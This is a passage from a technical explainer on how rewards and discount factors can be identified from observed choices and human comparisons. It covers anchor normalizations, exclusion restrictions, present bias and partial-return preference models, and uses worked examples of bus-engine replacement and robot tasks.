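| Replace at low mileage | −5 | 0 | −2.3 | −1.825 |
| Keep at high mileage | −3 | 2 | 0 | 0.325 |
| Replace at high mileage | −5 | 0 | 0.7 | −0.325 |
| V(low) − V(high) | 2.32 | 2.32 | −0.68 | 0.82 |

Setting replacement to zero is false, since an engine costs 5, but it does no harm here. It adds 5 to every reward, so the manager collects an extra 5 each period whatever he does. Both state values rise by 50 and the difference between them stays the same. The analyst needed to know only that replacement costs the same at either mileage. (This would no longer hold if some action could end the process, because the extra payments would then stop.)

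Setting the payoff from keeping the engine to zero at both mileages is a different sort of mistake, because the true payoff is 3 lower for a worn engine than for a fresh one. The manager still replaces worn engines far more often, and the only remaining explanation is that the payoff from replacement is 3 higher at high mileage. The recipe therefore returns replacement payoffs of −2.3 at low mileage and +0.7 at high mileage, and a high-mileage bus is estimated to be worth more than a low-mileage one.

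The lecture note calls an anchor a normalization and not a restriction, whereas Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both descriptions are fair. An anchor doesn't rule out any pattern of choices, so no choice data can count against it, but it does rule out almost all of the rewards that could explain those choices. Abbring and Daljord (2019) similarly note in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that, without further restrictions, the data can't refute setting a reference action's utility to zero, but that doing so may change what the model predicts in new circumstances.

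Some questions have the same answer under any anchor. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that, as long as γ and the transition rule stay fixed, all the rewards that fit the data give the same difference in value between two policies from a given starting state. For example, a company with a low-mileage bus could replace the engine every period or only at high mileage. Leaving the shocks aside, the true rewards give these policies totals of −50.0 and −23.7. If the reward for keeping the engine is set to zero, the totals are −23.0 and +3.3. The second policy is better by 26.3 in both cases, so a company choosing only between these two policies would make the same choice with the wrong anchor.

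### Averages, states and neural networks

Sometimes the average reward across actions is known even though no single action's reward is. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, fix the average reward in each state under a reference policy, which is a chosen set of probabilities for the actions. Rawat and Rust describe the simplest case, in which a known policy has zero expected reward in every state. If the policy always takes one action, that action is an ordinary anchor. If it takes all actions equally often, the rewards in each state must sum to zero, as in the last column of the table.

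That column shows that an average can be as arbitrary as an anchor. The true rewards sum to −5 at low mileage and −8 at high mileage. Assuming that they sum to zero understates the immediate-reward advantage of keeping over replacing by 1.35 in each state. The method is more persuasive when the average comes from data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* suggests using a second data set that records outcomes under the observed behaviour, such as patients' results under standard care. For buses, the company's accounts could supply average spending at each mileage, though someone would still have to convert dollars into units of the noise scale.

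Averages also help when people rarely take the anchor action. If 5 of 1,000 readers quit at an episode, its estimated value is 5.30, and if 10 quit, it is 4.61, so five people can change the estimate by about 0.7. *Deep PQR* (2020), an earlier machine-learning method, relies on an anchor action that appears often in the data, typically doing nothing. The 2025 work reports that its own method was more stable when anchor actions were rare or there were many actions to choose from.

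The original version of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning used no anchor. According to Rawat and Rust, Justin Fu and colleagues proved in 2018 that the method recovers the reward up to a constant if the reward depends only on the state and each action's outcome is certain. Requiring the reward to depend only on the state rules out most shaping, because a potential that differs between states usually makes the reward depend on where an action leads, and hence on the action.

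Unlike an anchor, restricting the reward to depend only on the state can conflict with the data. In the bus example, the action alone decides the next mileage. If the reward didn't depend on the action, the gap in Q between keeping and replacing would be 0.9 × (V(high) − V(low)) at either mileage, and the manager would replace fresh engines as often as worn ones. He replaces 5% of fresh engines and 52% of worn ones, so no state-only reward fits. A state-only reward wouldn't suit the serial either, since only readers who choose to buy an episode pay for it. Lee and colleagues needed the quitting anchor because they wanted rewards that depend on the action.

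More flexible estimators still need an assumption. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025), by Enoch Kang and colleagues, introduces the GLADIUS estimator, which uses one neural network to represent Q and another to represent the expected value of the next state. The reward is Q minus γ times that expected value. Rawat and Rust explain that this approach can learn from recorded transitions without a model of the transition rule, but still assumes an anchor action.

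### An anchor in learning from human feedback

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2023) applies the economists' model to training AI systems. Its data are the recorded actions of one person rather than pairwise comparisons. The method estimates the person's choice probabilities and Q values, infers the rewards from them, and then searches for the best policy under those rewards while penalizing actions for which the data provide little information.

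To make Q unique, Li and colleagues assume that some action a₀ has Q(s,a₀) = 0 in every state. This fixes the anchor's value instead of its reward. The two are the same for quitting a serial, because nothing comes afterwards. If the person goes on making choices after a₀, a value of zero means that the immediate reward exactly cancels the discounted value of the future in every state. That is hard to believe when a₀ is waiting or doing nothing. Li and colleagues also assume that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so future rewards can't be negative. For a person who cares at all about the future, Q(s,a₀) can then be zero only if a₀ earns nothing and leads to states where the person never earns anything again, so the assumption, taken literally, requires an anchor very like quitting.

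Li and colleagues remark that the assumption does not affect their further analysis. That is right for the choice probabilities, which are the same under any normalization, but the policy can change. They infer rewards using the person's own γ and then plan with no discounting, whereas potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged only if both steps use the same γ. In the bus example, a manager who cared only about the present month would keep every engine under the true rewards, but would replace every worn one under the rewards that set the payoff for keeping to zero.

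### Declining both

A rater who compares two chatbot answers cannot reject both. One remedy would be to add a third button for this. If rejection has utility zero and the logit model holds for all three options, then u(A) = log(P(A)/P(neither)), and likewise for B. Suppose raters choose A, B and neither 60%, 30% and 10% of the time for one prompt, and 20%, 10% and 70% of the time for another. A beats B two to one on both prompts, so ordinary comparisons would give the same result for both. With the third button, the utilities of A and B are 1.79 and 1.10 for the first prompt, and −1.25 and −1.95 for the second.

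Whether zero is the right number depends on what happens after someone presses the button. Van der Laan and colleagues think an outside option may reasonably have an immediate reward of zero, but its value also includes later rewards and so may not be zero. If rejecting both answers ends the conversation, the button resembles quitting a serial, and zero is a fair guess for both reward and value. If it produces two new answers, it resembles waiting and is worth more for an easy question, where the next attempt will probably succeed, than for a hard one. A paid rater may face no consequences and press the button whenever both answers fall below some standard, which is probably higher for a question about drug doses than for a request for a limerick. In the last two cases the anchor's utility varies with the prompt, and setting it to zero everywhere would repeat the mistake of setting the cost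 of keeping an engine to zero at every mileage.

The third option also brings back the red-bus objection to the logit model. If A and B are nearly identical, offering both instead of one should hardly change how often people reject everything. But the model predicts that a rejection rate of one half with a single answer falls to a third with two.

A stock reply such as "I don't know" could be the anchor instead, if raters compared it with other answers to every prompt. But how good that reply is also varies by prompt, since admitting ignorance is better than guessing at a drug dose but useless when someone asks for the capital of France. Where measured outcomes exist, they may be a safer anchor. If the help desk in the printer example records whether each printer ended up working, the average outcome for each type of problem could set the level of the scores, as records of standard care would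 for patients.

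## Separating patience from payoff

The anchor recipe takes γ as given. Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, report that most economics studies fix γ between 0.9 and 0.99, while those that estimate it often arrive at lower values. The assumed value matters because the same record of choices can come from a patient agent or from an impatient one with different rewards.

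### Every discount factor fits the bus data

In the two-state bus example, set the reward for replacing an engine to 0 at both mileages, which is harmless as long as an engine costs the same at either. The first step of the recipe then gives

V(low) − V(high) = log π(replace|high) − log π(replace|low) = −0.65 + 2.97 = 2.32.

This difference doesn't depend on γ, because replacing the engine leads to low mileage from either state. A manager who keeps an engine ends up with a high-mileage bus instead of a low-mileage one, so he gives up 2.32 of value next period, and he weighs that loss by γ. The log-odds of keeping (the logarithm of the odds) are therefore r(keep) − 2.32γ. The data put them at 2.92 for low mileage and −0.08 for high mileage, so

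r(keep, low) = 2.92 + 2.32γ

r(keep, high) = −0.08 + 2.32γ

Every γ from 0 up to 1 comes with a pair of rewards that fits the choices perfectly.

| | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for keeping at low mileage | 2.9 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| Reward for keeping at high mileage | −0.1 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Reward for replacing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of keeping, low | 0.949 | 0.949 | 0.949 |
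| Probability of keeping, high | 0.479 | 0.479 | 0.479 |

The manager in the first column ignores the future and replaces about half of his worn engines because keeping one is no better than replacing it this month. The manager in the last column replaces just as many, although each replacement leaves him 2 worse off this month, because he wants a fresh engine next month. Both would say that a worn engine costs 3 more to run than a fresh one, so the data do settle that much. (Keeping leads to high mileage from both states, so the future drops out when we subtract one reward from the other.)

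If the price of an engine fell permanently by 1, the two managers would respond differently. The manager with γ = 0 would go from replacing 52% of worn engines to replacing 75%. The manager with γ = 0.9 would replace only 68%, because he knows engines will be just as cheap next month, which makes owning a fresh one less valuable.

One more fact about payoffs is enough to find γ here. If the analyst learns that the payoff from keeping a low-mileage engine exceeds the payoff from replacing it by 5, then 2.92 + 2.32γ = 5 and γ = 0.9. An appendix by Abbring and Daljord covers the use of a known difference between two payoffs in the general model. The difference has to be in units of the noise scale, and it has to be accurate. A difference of 4.5 would imply γ = 0.68, and 5.5 would imply a γ above 1, which the model doesn't allow.

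### When only the future changes

Analysts seldom know the size of a payoff difference, but they can sometimes argue that it is zero. Abbring and Daljord study this case, which they call an exclusion restriction. An action has the same immediate reward in two states, s₁ and s₂, but leads to different futures. If people choose the action more often in one state than in the other, they must care about the future.

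Fix the anchor's reward at zero and write D(s) for the average value of the next state after the action minus the average value after the anchor. The log-odds of the action against the anchor are then r(s) + γ · D(s). Subtracting one state's log-odds from the other's removes the reward, which leaves what economists call a moment condition:

log-odds in s₁ − log-odds in s₂ = γ · (D(s₁) − D(s₂))

The left side can be estimated directly from the data. The right side depends on the state values, which follow from the anchor's choice probabilities once γ is fixed, so γ is the only unknown.

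We can try this on the buses by adding a middle mileage state. Keeping an engine moves the bus from low to middle or from middle to high, and replacing it always returns the bus to low. Suppose managers keep 97.4% of engines at low mileage, 88.0% at middle and 26.8% at high, and the analyst knows that running costs are the same at low and middle mileage. The log-odds of keeping are 3.62 at low and 1.99 at middle, a drop of 1.63. Since the immediate payoff is the same, the drop must come from the next state, which is middle for a low-mileage bus and high for a middle-mileage one. The replacement probabilities at high and middle give the difference in value between those two states, log 0.732 − log 0.120 = 1.81, so γ = 1.63/1.81 = 0.90.

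A small error in the assumed costs would invalidate this estimate. If running an engine costs 0.2 more at middle mileage than at low, but the analyst assumes no difference, the same calculation on that manager's choices gives a γ of about 1.02. Abbring and Daljord call the restriction questionable for Rust's buses, since it requires part of the cost curve to be flat.

They give more plausible cases from other markets. Under a Medicare drug plan that Amy Finkelstein and colleagues studied, patients paid 25% of the cost of their drugs until their yearly spending passed $2,510, and the full cost after that. A prescription helps a patient as much at $1,500 of spending as at $2,400, but buying it at $2,400 brings the higher price closer. If patients near the threshold cut back before they reach it, they are looking ahead. Drivers in a petrol station's reward scheme bought more often as they got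 closer to earning a prize, although a tank of petrol was presumably no more useful to them.

### Why two discount factors can fit

In the bus example, the moment condition is linear in γ and has one solution, because replacement removes the effect of the past. In other settings, the state values change with γ, so the right side is a curve that can cross a given level more than once.

Abbring and Daljord construct an example with three states and two actions. The agent chooses the first action 50% of the time in one state and 49% in another, and its reward is the same in both. Either of two discount factors, 0.34 or 0.95, explains the resulting log-odds difference of 0.04. At γ = 0.34, the two states' futures differ by about 0.118, and the agent gives that difference little weight. At γ = 0.95, they differ by only about 0.042, but the agent gives that difference nearly full weight, so multiplying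 the difference by γ gives about 0.04 in both cases.

Under mild conditions, an exclusion restriction provably leaves only a finite number of candidates for γ below any limit short of 1. A second restriction usually removes the false ones, at least with unlimited data. In one example, two restrictions have two solutions each and share only the true value, 0.90. Adding random errors to the choice probabilities, so small that the probabilities stayed the same to two decimal places, left the restrictions with no shared solution. The estimate of γ then became two ranges, 0.10 to 0.28 and 0.79 to 0.91.

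Magnac and Thesmar had earlier proposed a restriction that always gives a straight line. As in the bus example, it compares a plan of taking some action now and the anchor next period with a plan of taking the anchor both times. Both plans continue with the best available choices. They assume that the difference in value between the two plans is the same in two states. The gap in log-odds between those states then equals γ times a number that doesn't depend on γ and that the analyst can compute from the choice and transition probabilities. Unless that number is zero, at most one γ fits. But the difference in value mixes immediate rewards with later ones, so it's hard to think of a real situation where it would be the same in both states. For the buses, the two restrictions coincide because both plans end with a fresh engine.

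The two restrictions generally give different values of γ. In the three-state example, Magnac and Thesmar's restriction gives 0.31, while the restriction on rewards gives 0.34 or 0.95. Abbring and Daljord point out that applied papers often cite Magnac and Thesmar's theorem to justify a restriction on rewards, which the theorem doesn't cover. One such paper, on neighbourhood choice, assumed that last year's amenities affect people's expectations but not their enjoyment this year. That assumption may well be true, but it doesn't guarantee a unique γ.

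Unlike an anchor, an exclusion restriction can conflict with the data. In the two-state bus example, assuming that keeping has the same reward at both mileages would require 2.92 + 2.32γ to equal −0.08 + 2.32γ, which no γ satisfies, so that restriction can be ruled out. Other false restrictions do have a solution, and the analyst then gets the wrong γ with no warning.

### Bounds from the shape of the payoff

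An analyst may know only that running costs don't fall as mileage rises. In the three-mileage example, this means the reward for keeping at low mileage is at least as high as the reward for keeping at middle mileage. The difference between them is 1.63 − 1.81γ, so γ can't exceed 0.90. This assumption is weaker than the exclusion restriction, and it gives an upper limit on γ rather than an exact value.

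Hao and colleagues apply this idea to assumptions economists already make about payoffs. Inequality assumptions, such as that a payoff rises with prices or rises at a diminishing rate, put bounds on γ. Equality assumptions, such as that a cost doubles when all its components double, produce polynomial equations with a limited number of solutions. Their method doesn't require knowing any action's payoff in advance, so it also avoids the wrong-anchor problem, but it still assumes a noise distribution.

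They applied it to crop choices in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023. Farmers there often alternate corn with another crop, and the study sorts fields into types by how strictly the crops alternate. For fields where corn followed corn about 40% of the time, the assumption that payoffs rise with market profitability puts γ between 0.681 and 0.848, entirely below the values that most studies assume.

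### Present bias

Using a single γ assumes that people discount each additional step at the same rate. Richard Thaler's counterexample is a person who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow, but prefers two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. Economists often describe such a person with a second number, b, that scales down every reward after the present. A future reward t steps away then has weight bγᵗ, and setting b = 1 gives ordinary discounting with γ alone.

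*Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020; online 2025) extends the analysis to agents who know they will be biased again later. Even with a fixed anchor, for any values of b and γ, some set of rewards fits the choices. Two exclusion restrictions usually reduce the possible pairs of values to a finite number.

Their simplest example has three periods. In the second, only one period remains, and the agent weights it by bγ, so choices made then reveal only the product. To separate b from γ, the analyst also needs choices from the first period, when the agent looks two periods ahead. Suppose one person has b = 0.8 and γ = 0.9, and another has b = 0.9 and γ = 0.8. Both give the next period a weight of 0.72. They weight the period after that by 0.648 and 0.576 respectively, and the analyst has to use differences of this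 size to estimate b.

In simulations, Abbring and colleagues could easily estimate the product precisely, but not the separate numbers. They suggest looking for preference reversals like Thaler's, or for people who pay to restrict their own future choices, since both follow directly from present bias.

### Several agents with different patience

Agents who want the same thing but differ in patience are another source of information. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, give the example of intensive-care doctors, some of whom take patients off ventilators sooner than others. Their method assumes that all experts share one reward, which depends only on the state. Each additional expert provides a full set of choice probabilities but adds only one γ and one set of state values to the unknowns.

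For any proposed set of discount factors, the analyst can check whether a single reward reproduces every expert's choices. If the discount factors are wrong, there may be no such reward, or a false one may fit perfectly. Yao and colleagues tried every combination of discount factors, in steps of 0.01, in a toy environment where experts trade the size of a reward against the chance of getting it. With two experts, every pair had a reward that fit, and about 40% of these rewards transferred badly to new tasks. With three experts, only the true discount factors had a reward that fit.

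Rawat and Rust cite this work as showing that experts with different horizons identify both rewards and discount factors, but the evidence comes only from searches in three small environments that the researchers designed. In the two-state bus example, no number of managers would be enough to identify both. Each manager's choices would confirm that a worn engine costs 3 more to run and give one equation linking the payoff from keeping a fresh engine to that manager's own γ, so ten managers would supply ten equations for eleven unknowns. With three mileage states, two managers would generally be enough. Identification also depends heavily on the assumption that the experts share a reward, because a doctor who acts sooner may simply care more about the risks of ventilation.

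### What comparisons can add

A judge can compare sequences that no agent ever chooses between, so researchers can vary the timing of a reward directly. Whether this helps identify the discount factor γ depends on how long the sequences are. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, prove that one-step segments carry no information about γ if judges score them by partial return, the summed reward within the segment. Discounting gives the first step weight 1, the second γ, the third γ², and so on, so the return of a one-step segment doesn't depend on γ.

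In the printer example, judges who score single replies by immediate reward would prefer the guess to the question 98% of the time, however patient they are, although asking is the better policy once γ exceeds 2/3. A developer could therefore learn every immediate reward exactly and still not know whether to train the model to guess or to ask. Reward models for chatbots usually work from single answers, and a developer who trains on them as if γ were 0 is assuming that value, because the raters' comparisons don't determine it.

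Knox and colleagues also prove that comparisons based on regret identify the optimal policies even when γ is unknown, given unlimited data on all pairs of segments. These comparisons need not identify γ itself. If judges compare one-step segments by regret, an analyst can use the advantages as rewards, and the predicted comparisons are then the same for every discount factor. The analyst can still identify the optimal actions because they are the ones with zero regret.

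Two-step segments do contain information about γ under partial return. Take two actions, A and B, and ask judges to compare "A then B" with "B then A". The discounted totals are r(A) + γr(B) and r(B) + γr(A). With a noise scale of 1, the log-odds that "A then B" wins are the difference between them:

r(A) + γr(B) − r(B) − γr(A) = (r(A) − r(B))(1 − γ)

Comparing A with B alone gives log-odds of r(A) − r(B). Dividing the first by the second leaves 1 − γ.

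Suppose a judge prefers A to B 88.1% of the time when the two are compared on their own, which corresponds to a reward difference of 2, and prefers "A then B" to "B then A" 55% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 0.2 in discounted reward. Then 1 − γ = 0.2/2 = 0.1, so γ = 0.9. With the same rewards, a judge with γ = 0.5 would prefer "A then B" 73% of the time, and a judge who doesn't discount would be indifferent. The standard error of γ is about 0.10 with 100 comparisons of each kind and about 0.01 with 10,000.

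Swapping the order of two actions works like an exclusion restriction because it changes when the rewards arrive but not the rewards themselves. This requires that both orders be possible and that each action have the same reward in either position. A help desk can apologize before or after explaining a delay, but many other pairs of actions don't meet these conditions. For example, asking what is wrong with a printer is of little use once the printer works.

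The calculation also assumes the same noise scale for short and long segments. If judges find two-step segments harder and their noise is twice as large, a judge with γ = 0.8 will produce the same 55%, and the analyst will report 0.9. Using only two-step segments avoids this problem. For any third action C, the analyst can compare "A then C" with "B then C", and "C then A" with "C then B". The log-odds are r(A) − r(B) for the first comparison and γ(r(A) − r(B)) for the second, both divided by the same unknown noise scale, so dividing the second by the first gives γ. In the example above, this design needs roughly four times as many comparisons of each kind for the same standard error.

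Finally, judges have to score by discounted reward. Someone who likes a sequence to end well may prefer "B then A", and the formula would then return a γ above 1. A judge who adds up rewards without discounting will produce a γ of 1, however impatient that person is in daily life. If judges discount and sum advantages, and the advantages of A and B are also the same in either position, the formula gives the right γ but the analyst will mistake advantages for rewards.

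Longer segments can test for present bias, provided judges imagine living through each one from its first step. If two segments differ only in the order of A and B in the first two positions, the log-odds of choosing the one with A first are (1 − bγ)(r(A) − r(B)). If both segments start with some action C, and A and B fill the second and third positions, the log-odds are bγ(1 − γ)(r(A) − r(B)). With a reward difference of 2, b = 0.8 and γ = 0.9, judges would choose the segment with A before B 63.6% of the time without C and 53.6% of the time with it. Judges with no present bias (b = 1) and γ = 0.72 would also choose it 63.6% of the time without C, but 59.9% of the time with it.

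## Comparing short clips of behaviour by their total reward

Training an agent from people's comparisons requires an assumption about what a person adds up while watching a segment. The usual assumption is the partial return model, in which the person sums the rewards in each segment and tends to prefer the segment with the larger sum. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this model to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents without giving them the true reward. According to *SP3O* (2026), most work in the field still uses it, without discounting.

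### A backflip from 900 comparisons

In the 2017 experiments, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task and then watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. They could prefer either clip, call the two equally good, or say that they couldn't compare them. An average answer took three to five seconds. A neural network assigned a reward to every step, and the researchers fitted it so that the summed rewards predicted the answers:

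P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = logistic(sum of r over clip 1 − sum of r over clip 2)

This is the static logit model with partial return as the utility and a noise scale of 1. The formula has no γ, so it describes a person who doesn't care when rewards occur within a clip.

While people compared clips, an agent trained using rewards from the current version of the reward network. People then compared clips of the agent's new behaviour, and the researchers used their answers to correct the network. When the researchers used only comparisons from the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so its rallies never ended.

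One comparison constrains only the difference between the two clips' total rewards. The network must be trained on other clips with similar moments to attribute that difference to particular moments. Comparing single frames would make this easier, but people need time to understand what they are looking at. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more informative per clip but less informative per frame.

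In simulated robotics, agents trained on 700 human answers per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Results on Atari games, with 5,500 answers per game, were more mixed. The researchers also taught a hopping robot to do backflips by making 900 comparisons themselves in less than an hour.

In the Atari driving game Enduro, people tended to favour any progress towards passing another car, and an agent trained on their preferences did better than one trained on the game's own score. Getting closer to a car is valuable because it can lead to passing it later, so these judges were probably not just adding up the points inside each clip, as the model assumes.

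Christiano and colleagues discarded the pairs that people couldn't compare. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) argue that a failure to compare contains information. Someone who watches a fast drive and a safe drive may be unable to choose because speed and safety conflict, rather than because the question is confusing. Their model gives each clip a separate score for each goal, and makes "incomparable" the most likely answer when each clip is far better than the other on a different goal.

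### Clips of every length

If people judge by partial return, what we can identify from their answers depends on which clips they compare. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works this out for unlimited data, assuming γ and the noise scale are known.

The most favourable case allows comparisons between all possible fragments of behaviour, whatever their length and starting point. These comparisons determine the reward of every step that can occur. The proof needs only comparisons between a single step and an empty fragment. The empty fragment has a total reward of zero, so the log-odds of preferring the step equal its reward.

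In the two-state bus example, keeping a worn engine for a month has a reward of −3, so a judge would prefer it to nothing happening with probability logistic(−3), or 4.7%. Replacing a worn engine has a reward of −5, so the judge would prefer that to nothing happening 0.7% of the time. Under the shaped reward that gave +5 for replacing a worn engine, the probability would rise to 99.3%. The judge's answers therefore make it easy to tell the two rewards apart, which is impossible from the manager's own choices.

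Asking someone to compare a clip with nothing is odd, but two clips that begin the same way serve the same purpose. For example, one clip could show a manager keeping a fresh engine for a month, and the other could show the same month followed by a second in which he keeps the now worn engine. The first month cancels, and with γ = 0.9 the longer clip is worth 0.9 × (−3) = −2.7 more, so judges should prefer it 6.3% of the time. Both comparisons require clips of different lengths and a judge who treats the missing month as worth exactly zero, which makes the empty fragment an anchor, like quitting a serial.

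### Complete histories from the start

Now suppose that judges compare only complete histories, each beginning where the agent can begin and continuing indefinitely. Skalse and colleagues prove that these comparisons fix the reward only up to potential shaping, with the condition that the potential h is equal in all starting states. (They also reveal nothing about states the agent can never reach.)

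Shaping changes the total reward of a complete history by −h(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, as in the manager's case. If h is the same in every starting state, every total changes by the same amount, so no comparison changes.

Suppose every bus starts with a fresh engine. Under the original reward, the discounted total is −27 for keeping the engine forever and −50 for replacing it every month. The shaped reward gives the same two totals. If we use the log-probabilities of the manager's choices as the reward, the totals are −6.7 and −29.7. The difference is 23 in all three cases, so judges would answer every question the same way. Comparing complete histories that all begin in one state therefore can't distinguish the reward from the soft advantage, even if the judges add up rewards.

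If some histories begin with a worn engine, the shaped reward adds 10 to their totals and leaves the other totals unchanged. Comparisons between a history that starts fresh and one that starts worn would then reveal the shaping. They would still give no information about h in any state where no history begins, so an environment with few starting states leaves h nearly as undetermined as the manager's choices did.

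### Why errors are informative

These results depend on judges making errors of a particular kind. A judge who never errs always prefers a clip with a total reward of 3 to one with a total of 1, and would do the same if the first total were 300, so the answers show only which total is larger. With logistic noise, judges err less often as the gap between the totals grows, so the error rate also shows the size of the gap.

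If a judge's error rate doesn't depend on the gap in total reward between two clips, we can't infer the size of the gap from the judge's choices. For example, a judge who presses the wrong button 5% of the time whatever the clips show will choose the clip with the higher total reward 95% of the time in every unequal pair, so we can recover only the order of the clips.

Even the order of clips can sometimes reveal the relative sizes of rewards, because clips of different lengths add up different numbers of rewards. Skalse and colleagues construct an example in which one action earns 1 and another earns 1 + γ. Doing the first action twice then ties with doing the second once, and the only changes to the rewards that preserve this tie multiply both by the same positive number. In another of their examples, only the first step earns a reward, and any positive value for it gives the same order.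 How much a perfectly accurate judge reveals therefore depends on the environment.

The amount of noise in people's answers indicates the size of the reward gap only if the noise has the assumed form. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time and follow the logistic formula otherwise. Under that assumption, 88.1% agreement implies a gap of about 2.5, compared with 2 under the logistic formula alone.

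Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object that error rates are a poor measure of importance. Nearly everyone would prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and nearly everyone would prefer sound medical advice to dangerous advice. The model would treat both improvements as equally large. Real data sets also tend to contain only one judgement of each pair, which is not enough to estimate an error rate for that pair. (A network can pool similar pairs, but then its estimate depends on which pairs it treats as similar.)

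Whitfill and Slocum asked five people how much they would pay for one answer over another, and collected more than 25,000 such amounts. The amounts were more concentrated around the middle than a logistic distribution, with thinner tails. They count this as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, but it is weak evidence because the model assumes logistic noise around the gap for a single pair, whereas the pooled amounts also vary because some pairs differ more than others. Whitfill and Slocum's spelling example is more convincing, and shows that a gap measured in units of noise may not be the gap that a developer cares about.

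### A constant that can reverse the goal

Knox and colleagues judge partial return much less favourably than the theorem on fragments suggests. They consider segments of equal length, which is what people normally compare. Adding a constant c to the reward of every step adds the same amount to both sums, so it cancels out. Drago and colleagues note that this shift is the only thing the comparisons leave undetermined when there is a single goal.

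Adding a constant c to every reward does not change what the agent should do if the process never ends. When γ is below 1, this addition is potential shaping with h = −c/(1 − γ) in every state. If the process can end, h must be zero once it is over, because no rewards follow. Adding c is then no longer potential shaping, and it can change what the agent should do.

A robot gets a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal three steps away. The direct route totals −3 and a ten-step detour totals −10, so the direct route is better. If we add 2 to every reward, the direct route totals 3, the detour totals 10, and the robot does best by never arriving. Any two-step segment sums to −2 before the change and +2 after it, so judges who compare total rewards are indifferent between all such segments in both cases. An analyst can't tell from their answers whether the robot should reach the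 goal or avoid it.

Both results are correct. The theorem allows fragments of different lengths, and comparing them fixes the constant. Knox and colleagues get the same effect by letting some segments end early and setting the reward to zero after the end. Suppose a robot reaches the goal on the first step of one three-step clip and then sits idle, but moves for all three steps of another. At a reward of −1 per step, the clips sum to −1 and −3, and judges prefer the early arrival 88.1% of the time. At +1 per step, they prefer it only 11.9% of the time. In the experiments by Knox and colleagues, leaving out clips that end early severely damaged learning under partial return, with both simulated and human judges.

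The remedy depends on judges valuing idle time at zero. If they dislike watching an idle robot and score each idle step at −2, the clip with the early arrival totals −5, and they will prefer the clip in which the robot keeps moving. An analyst who assumes idle steps are worth zero will then infer a reward of +1 per step, which reverses the goal again. Judges may also value time after the end above zero, because they think a robot that finishes early can start another job.

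Christiano and colleagues knew that comparisons don't determine the level of the rewards, and shifted them to average zero. This shift alone would be risky in a task that can end, because a reward of −1 per step would become 0 and the agent would have no reason to finish. But they had also removed early endings from their tasks, in most cases replacing them with penalties, because an ending can give away information about the goal, for example when an episode stops as soon as a robot falls over. Knox and colleagues point out that other researchers also force episodes to a fixed length, but don't present this as a way to deal with the undetermined reward level.

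Skalse and colleagues leave open what comparisons determine about the reward in general when fragments have a minimum or maximum length. Requiring all fragments to be the same length is one such case. The extreme is one-step fragments, where comparisons also give no information about the discount factor γ.

### The same ranking with a different best action

Knox and colleagues also show that preferences from a judge who never errs can fail to identify the best action. In their example, an agent can choose a safe action with reward 0 or a gamble with equal chances of reward 11 and −10. The gamble is better because its average reward is 0.5. If the winning reward were 9 instead of 11, the gamble would average −0.5 and the safe action would be better, but the judge would still rank the three outcomes in the same order.

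The judge compares clips of what happened, which can show a win, a loss or the safe outcome. In both versions, the judge ranks a win above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above a loss, so an analyst who sees only the rankings can't know whether the agent should gamble.

In theory, noise in the judges' choices solves this. The agent should gamble if the win is further above the safe outcome than the loss is below it, and in that case judges prefer a win to safety more reliably than they prefer safety to a loss. In practice, this difference is much easier to detect with noisier judges. At a noise scale of 1, judges would wrongly prefer safety to a win about 2 times in 100,000 if the win has a reward of 11, and about 12 times if it has a reward of 9. At a noise scale of 10, they would prefer a win to safety 75.0% of the time if the reward is 11 and 71.1% if it is 9, and they would prefer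 safety to a loss 73.1% of the time. About 4,000 comparisons of each kind would then be enough to distinguish either of the first two rates from the third.

Knox and colleagues tested such gambles in small simulated grid worlds, using ten worlds for each pair of possible rewards and 3,000 comparisons in each world. When the possible rewards were 1,000 and −50, partial return did not produce a near-optimal policy in any of the ten worlds, with or without noise in the judgements. When they were 100 and −1,000, it produced one in all ten worlds with noise but in none without it.

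Another solution is to have judges compare decisions instead of outcomes. A judge who compares by regret and knows the odds will prefer the gamble to safety when a win is worth 11, even after watching it lose, and will prefer safety when a win is worth 9. Skalse and colleagues consider judges who compare lotteries over complete histories with known probabilities. Without noise, these preferences determine the reward up to a positive scale factor and shaping with the same potential at every starting state. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that shaping and scaling the reward correspond exactly to shifting and scaling the totals, neither of which changes how a judge ranks lotteries by their average total.

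The problem also arises in deterministic tasks. Suppose an agent can end a task in one step with a reward of −3, or in two steps with a reward of −1 each. The two-step route is better, but it would be worse if each of its steps had a reward of −2. In both cases, a judge who compares single steps will rank each step of the two-step route above the step with a reward of −3.

### One comparison and two judges

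All these theorems assume that judges add up rewards. Suppose we don't know what they add up. In the two-state bus example, keeping a worn engine has a reward of −3 and replacing it has a reward of −5. We ask two judges to compare these choices over one month. The first looks only at the reward, while the second looks at long-run value, as the manager does.

| What the judge weighs | Prefers keeping, low mileage | Prefers keeping, high mileage |
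|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 99.3% | 88.1% |
| Long-run value | 94.9% | 47.9% |

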